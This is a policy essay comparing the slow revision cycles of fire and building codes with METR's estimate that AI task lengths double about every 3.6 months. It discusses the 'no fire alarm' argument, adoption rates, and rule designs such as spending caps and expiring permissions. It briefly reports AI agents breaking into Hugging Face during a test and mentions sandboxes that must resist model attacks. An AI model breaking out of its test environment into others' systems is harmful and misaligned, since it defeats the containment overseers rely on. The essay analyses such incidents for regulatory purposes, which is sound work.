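Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* starts from a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to complete a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Students who were alone reacted 75 percent of the time, but students sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10 percent of the time. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported the smoke, even once they were coughing. According to Yudkowsky, people in that position fear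 looking foolish more than they doubt that there is a fire. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, since most alarms are false. But everybody hears it and knows that everybody else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave.

Yudkowsky thinks that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across the board, will never produce such a signal, because people will always be able to dispute the warning signs. Experts close to a breakthrough often cannot see it coming. Wilbur Wright guessed in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent sure that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and ran one three years later. Impressive feats by AI don't settle the matter either, because the first will be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. When a computer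 beat the world chess champion in 1997, people mostly learned that chess was easier for computers than they had thought.

Most of the well-known researchers on a conference panel had agreed that AGI was far off. Yudkowsky asked the panel to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers.

One reader replied that people respond to fire alarms because schools have drilled them since childhood, so governments could pick a somewhat arbitrary threshold and practise responding to it. This is the most useful of the early replies because a drill works even if people disagree about what the signal proves. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni proposed watching for "canaries", achievements that would show AGI was getting close. A forum post, *New article from Oren Etzioni*, objects that there may be too little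 time between the canaries and AGI.

The warning signs in AI can be open to dispute, as in November 2026, when two writers who follow the subject closely reached opposite conclusions. METR had studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, probably mostly because AI was doing some of the research, and concluded that time was running out. Twelve days later, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared a widely used forecasting method with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The method implied that by September AI could reliably do tasks that take a person almost 27 hours, while the companies' own figures implied about ten minutes.

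An explainer, *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, distinguishes an agreed sign of capability from a "warning shot", an incident that frightens people. The break-in at Hugging Face was a warning shot. In response, OpenAI paused some of its training and widened its monitoring. Sanders and Casar cited the attack when they argued for banning superintelligence, and OpenAI's Lehane proposed a legal duty to warn any organisation whose systems a model enters. But by early December Congress had passed no law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, all still pending. The state laws that set reporting deadlines began before the break-in.

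Five months is short by the standards of fire safety. New York set up its commission three months after the Triangle fire, but most of the laws came in 1912 or later. The more worrying difference is that AI can change a lot while legislators deliberate.

### Ten doublings in one code cycle

The International Code Council and the NFPA revise their main codes every three years, and states then take longer to adopt them. The U.S. Fire Administration warns that large batteries and new building materials are already outpacing this cycle.

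The NFPA can change a code faster in an emergency by issuing a tentative interim amendment. Three-quarters of the committee must agree both that the change is sound and that it cannot wait. The amendment lasts until the next edition, when the committee reconsiders it through the ordinary process. But it alters only the model code, so a city that has already adopted that edition generally has to adopt the amendment separately for it to apply there.

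METR measures AI progress by the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would double ten times in a three-year code cycle, a roughly 1,000-fold increase.

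| Interval | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days (California's reporting deadline) | 0.14 | 1.1 times |
| Three months (retests for the AIUC-1 certificate) | 0.8 | 1.8 times |
| One year (Illinois's audits) | 3.3 | 10 times |
| Three years (a model code's cycle) | 10 | About 1,000 times |

The best public models can now handle tasks that would take a person up to 27 hours. A thousandfold increase would raise that to nearly 14 years of full-time work.

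The thousandfold figure is unreliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under every variation. But a 10 percent change either way would turn the thousandfold figure into anything from about 550 to about 2,200. The task lengths are even less certain. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted a length of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, judged this much too cautious because a new model had already reached about 12 hours. METR's November figure, on a new set of tasks, was close to the original forecast.

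The trend also mostly covers software tasks that a computer can mark. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But even a slower trend would be fast for fire codes. If the doubling time were a year, one three-year code cycle would bring an eightfold increase.

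### Does slow adoption buy time?

The best-known answer to this arithmetic is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025). They compare AI to electricity, which transformed the economy over decades. They argue that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, and that people and organisations change their habits slowly however fast the models improve. If they are right, regulators have much longer than the doubling time suggests.

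In a follow-up on their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they argue that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but most will not use it for much. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users chose one on any given day. In his talk *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan cites survey data in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

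Those figures date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones are mixed. Meta's chief executive said in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with its Muse agent in six weeks (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026). That is quick, but it is under 3 percent of the population, and people with accounts may not hand their errands to the agent. Adoption looks much further along inside the companies that build AI. OpenAI reported in November that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day.

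Slow adoption gives us time to respond to harms that grow with use, such as wrongful refunds and unfair hiring, but little time to respond to harms that need only one capable system. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were in a test, so the break-in did not depend on customers adopting them. It also counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that controlling AI does not look particularly hard. They concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself, which is close to what METR believes it has started to see at Anthropic. A critic argues in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that the effects may arrive gradually, but that this does not make AI like earlier technologies.

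### Rules that age more slowly

Some rules do not depend on how capable a model is. A payment system that stops refunds at $5,000 a day works the same whether the agent can handle a ten-minute task or a ten-year one, provided the agent cannot alter the system. But a rule that a sandbox must withstand a particular set of attacks goes out of date as soon as models learn new ones. Legislators can instead write the goal into law, such as that a test must not give a model access to other people's computers, and leave the list of attacks to a body that can update it monthly. Performance-based design in buildings works this way, and both approaches need someone competent to check the developer's claim to have met the goal.

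Automatic expiry is another remedy. At METR's rate, by the time a one-year rule lapses, models can do tasks about ten times as long as when it began, which is bad but better than a thousand times as long. If a safeguard lapses whenever legislators fail to renew it, a deadlocked parliament removes the protection. If what lapses is a permission, such as approval to run an agent with access to customers' saved cards, deadlock leaves the company without approval and gives it a reason to bring new evidence.

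Existing AI systems also have less need than existing buildings to be exempt from new rules. A supplier can fix a hosted model in one evening for ten thousand shops that use it, whereas Chicago could not put sprinklers in 400 schools in nine months. The main reason for exempting old buildings therefore does not apply to the EU's exemption for existing high-risk AI systems. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are an exception. Their developers cannot recall or repair the copies, so any rule for such models has to apply before release.

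The remaining option is to slow the technology itself. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Six weeks is about two-fifths of a doubling period. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other developers would continue their work.

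The whole industry would have to slow to less than a third of its present pace for task lengths to double only once a year. That would take an agreement among competing companies and probably among rival countries. Moving from a three-year rule cycle to a yearly one is also hard, but a government can do it alone.
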